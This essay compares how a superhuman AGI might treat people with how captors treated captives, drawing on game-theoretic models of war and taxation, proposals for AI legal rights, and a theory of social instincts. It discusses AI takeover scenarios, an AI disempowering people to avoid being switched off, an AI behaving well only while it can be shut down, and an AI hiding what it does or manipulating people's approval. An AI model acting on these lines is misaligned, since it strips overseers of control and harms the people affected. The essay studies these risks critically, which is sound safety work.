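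An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. If an AGI came to far exceed people at that work, they might find themselves in the position of Hume's creatures. The history of captivity suggests an argument for worrying about this:

1. Captors have often spared captives because they hoped for an exchange, feared retaliation or expected a profit.
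2. People could offer a superhuman AGI no exchange and no credible threat, and perhaps no profit.
3. Captors had human social instincts, and these often failed to protect captives once the other reasons had gone.
4. An AGI with human social instincts might therefore not spare people either.

In the repeated game, this is the case in which *b*, the benefit of having one's own captured people treated well, is zero. Let *m* be the value a captor places on a captive's welfare for its own sake, and *c* what the captor gives up by treating the captive decently. If the captive brings no other benefit, restraint is worthwhile only when *m* is at least as large as *c*. An AGI with vast resources might find *c* trivial, so even slight concern for people could be enough. But *c* would include everything the AGI could have done with the land and energy it left to them.

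### Retaliation without AI hostages

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats war as a lottery over a pot of resources. If one side wins with probability *p* and fighting destroys a share *x* of the pot, war is worth *p*(1 − *x*) to that side and (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*) to the other. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 40% of the original pot from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%.

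The weaker side can keep much less if the odds are lopsided. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of what was at stake, it would expect to get about 98% by fighting, so it would reject any deal that left people more than about 2%. If it were certain to win at no cost, it would have no reason to leave them anything. Goldstein therefore limits the analysis to AI with roughly human-level power, and compares conflict with a vastly stronger system to people stepping on ant-hills.

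Even a war with AI of human-level power could be hard to limit. In another of Goldstein's games, each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war, and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back makes sense only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can gain that confidence from shared customs and obvious boundaries, such as the distinction between soldiers and civilians.

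Goldstein expects many of these boundaries to be missing in a war with AI. Tit for tat works only if each side can retaliate in kind. AI systems might have no civilians or cities, and people might be unable to take AIs hostage, and so unable to threaten them with the same treatment that human captives receive.

Retaliation has not always required such a close match. The Lieber Code prescribed death in retaliation for enslaving Union prisoners, and the Abbasid vizier protected Muslim captives by threatening Christian civilians. Goldstein similarly proposes that people could publish a "price list" pairing each human city with a computing cluster they would attack if an AI attacked that city. But this would deter only an AI that people can still hurt, and they might not be able to hurt a superhuman AGI. Goldstein also suggests keeping civilian and military AIs separate, and giving AI systems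 a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

### Whether people would be worth keeping

Ransom and slavery gave captors a reason to spare people who could not threaten them, and an AGI might similarly want what people produce. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that this motive could restrain even an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. In Thompson's example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

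If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI buys their zinc instead of stealing it. If they cannot punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes only part of their output so that they stay. If they can do neither, the AI may still tax them, because people who lose everything stop producing. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI cares little about the future.

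Let *S* be what the AI gains by seizing everything at once, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets in every period from taxation. With *d* again as the weight on the next period, taxation is at least as good as seizure when

*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 10, the AI taxes people when *d* is at least 0.78. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

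This result depends on *T* being larger than *s*, so that the AI loses income in later periods if it ruins people. If it could replace them with machines that earned it 40 in each later period, *s* would be 40 and the threshold would rise to 1.17, so no AI could be patient enough to prefer taxation. A more patient AI would have even more reason to ruin people, because it would care more about the extra income it could earn without them.

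Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. An AI that was better than people at everything might still leave routine work to them, because its computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. This argument shows that both sides could gain from trade, but not that the AI would trade if it could take what people own. Suppose the land and energy that support one worker could instead run machines that produce twice as much. The AI could still gain by trading with the worker, but it would gain more by replacing him unless it had to respect his property.

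Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people. People could produce just enough to live on and promise to make more goods, such as zinc, only if the AI paid in advance. A patient enough AI would pay, since it cannot steal zinc that nobody has made yet. This too works only if the AI cannot easily make the zinc itself. If the AI needs nothing from people, Thompson suggests that it would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit harms such as pollution. But it might still want the land they live on, and it is unclear what they could pay with.

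Even if people remained useful, their position could be grim. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave them, but thinks it would provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output, and would avoid pointless cruelty. Greek slave-takers, however, left infants and old people behind. An AI that valued only output would have no reason to support people who could not work.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose using law to make trade more attractive than conflict. They expect many AIs to have goals that people dislike. People would want to switch off such an AI, which would give it a reason to disempower them first. That danger would give people more reason to act quickly. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it if it already expected them to shut it down.

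Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would solve this, because people could not credibly promise to respect it. Instead, they would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, much as corporations can. An AI might, for example, provide a cancer treatment in return for computing power. No court could enforce a contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other, because there might be nobody left to sue. But courts could enforce many small bargains, and the prospect of more would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. The exchanges at the Lamos River similarly limited how much either government could lose at once.

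This seems more promising for AIs of moderate power, the kind Salib and Goldstein model, than for a superhuman AGI that could ignore the courts. They argue that people will have something valuable to sell for much longer than many expect, partly because humans may remain better than AI at some tasks. That could protect people for a while, but not after their work lost its value.

### What human social instincts would add

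If an AGI had nothing to gain from people, their safety would depend on whether it cared about them. One way to make it care might be to imitate the instincts that lead people to care about each other. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes a theory of how these instincts work in the brain, partly in the hope of helping researchers make AGI safe. In the theory, a single brain circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether a person sees someone as a friend or an enemy and whether that someone is thinking about them.

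| | The other person is a friend | The other person is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about me | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer |
| Thinking about me | Approval: I want them to like and admire me | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail. Someone may not think about the sufferer at all, or may not really see them as a person. They may see the sufferer as an enemy and take pleasure in the suffering, or see the sufferer as too unimportant to matter much. Or they may wrongly believe the sufferer is doing well. People also have a motive to avoid sympathy, because it makes another's pain unpleasant to notice, and looking away is often easier than helping.

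Many captors fit this description. The Soviet soldiers near Stalingrad adopted the young German prisoner Willie, then killed him after they found the bodies of their scouts, as if he had changed from a friend into an enemy. The theory is speculative, and a historian could explain his death without it. But it shows how an AGI might have genuine sympathy for people and still be dangerous if it came to see them as enemies or as unimportant.

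Weakness does not always make someone seem unimportant. Most parents, for example, care intensely about their infants. This is some reason for hope, but parents have ties to their children that an AGI might not have to people.

Byrnes thinks the desire for approval often keeps people from looking away from suffering, because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion. Concern for reputation had a similar effect on captors. But a superhuman AGI might be able to hide what it did or manipulate people into approving of it. The desire for approval would then protect people only if it had become pride that did not depend on an audience. People do develop this kind of pride. For example, most captured French officers kept their parole after 1793, although their government had told them to break it.

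Sympathy could also be harmful if it worked too well. Byrnes notes that sympathy gives people some motive to make others happy against their will, for instance by slipping them drugs, though the desire for approval usually outweighs it. Zagorac describes a similar problem with Hume's notion of humanity, using the philosopher Michael Ridge's example of space travellers who find a people threatened by an ecological disaster. The people refuse to leave their planet, so the travellers move them by force, believing this is for their good. An AGI that cared only about people's happiness might keep them alive and comfortable but give them no say in how they lived.

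### Replies to the argument

Some captors remained fairly humane when the enemy could offer nothing in return, as the coalition did with its Iraqi prisoners after the 1991 ceasefire. Such cases show that restraint can outlast reciprocity, but those captors still had voters, allies or journalists to consider, and they had to hold back for only a few weeks or years. If an AGI had a 1% chance each year of abandoning its restraint, it would have a 96% chance of remaining restrained for four years but only a 37% chance of doing so for a century. The yearly risk might fall over time if the AGI had stable motives, but there is no comparable case in history.

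Powerful rivals might also restrain an AGI. In Thompson's model, competition between AIs helps people even if none of the AIs cares about them, as long as each AI wants what people produce and people can move between them. A rival that did care about people might also threaten to retaliate on their behalf. Outsiders have protected captives before, as when France asked Washington to spare Charles Asgill, but the Spanish Republicans held by Germany had no such protector. To have one, people would need at least one strong AGI on their side. Thompson also acknowledges that the AIs might collude or that one might become far more powerful than the rest.

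The strongest objection to the argument is that developers might be able to choose an AGI's motives. Armies had to work with the soldiers they had, but developers could try to give an AGI sympathy without schadenfreude and make it regard all people as friends, rather than reproduce the instincts that failed to protect captives in the past. The behavior of human captors would then matter much less.

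However, nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Thompson summarises two ways it can go wrong. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or the AI may learn a different goal that happens to produce good behaviour during training. Testing might not reveal the mistake, because an AI that developers can still switch off has a reason to behave well whatever its motives, like a captor whose enemy can retaliate. The most informative test would be to give the AI power over people who could not stop it, but if it failed, they might have no way to take the power back.

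### Where captivity is a poor guide

Captors and captives were equals by nature. A guard could imagine being a prisoner because he had the same kind of body and might himself be captured next month. Even a victorious government could expect to fight other wars in which it would want its own soldiers treated well. An AGI might never expect to be in a position like that of the people in its power, so the comparison with captivity is too optimistic.

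In other ways the comparison is too bleak. Many captors killed because they were afraid, had just lost friends, or had learned to hate the enemy. An AGI need not share any of these motives, and people would not necessarily be its enemies. But captives also died because their captors had other priorities, as when Germany chose to feed its army before Soviet prisoners. An AGI could make a similar choice about land or energy without hating anyone.

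Captors also had to rely on other people to carry out their orders, and some refused, as many soldiers did at Agincourt. An AGI that worked through copies of itself might not face such refusals. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that it would be harder for them to act together against people. Some might then refuse to take part.
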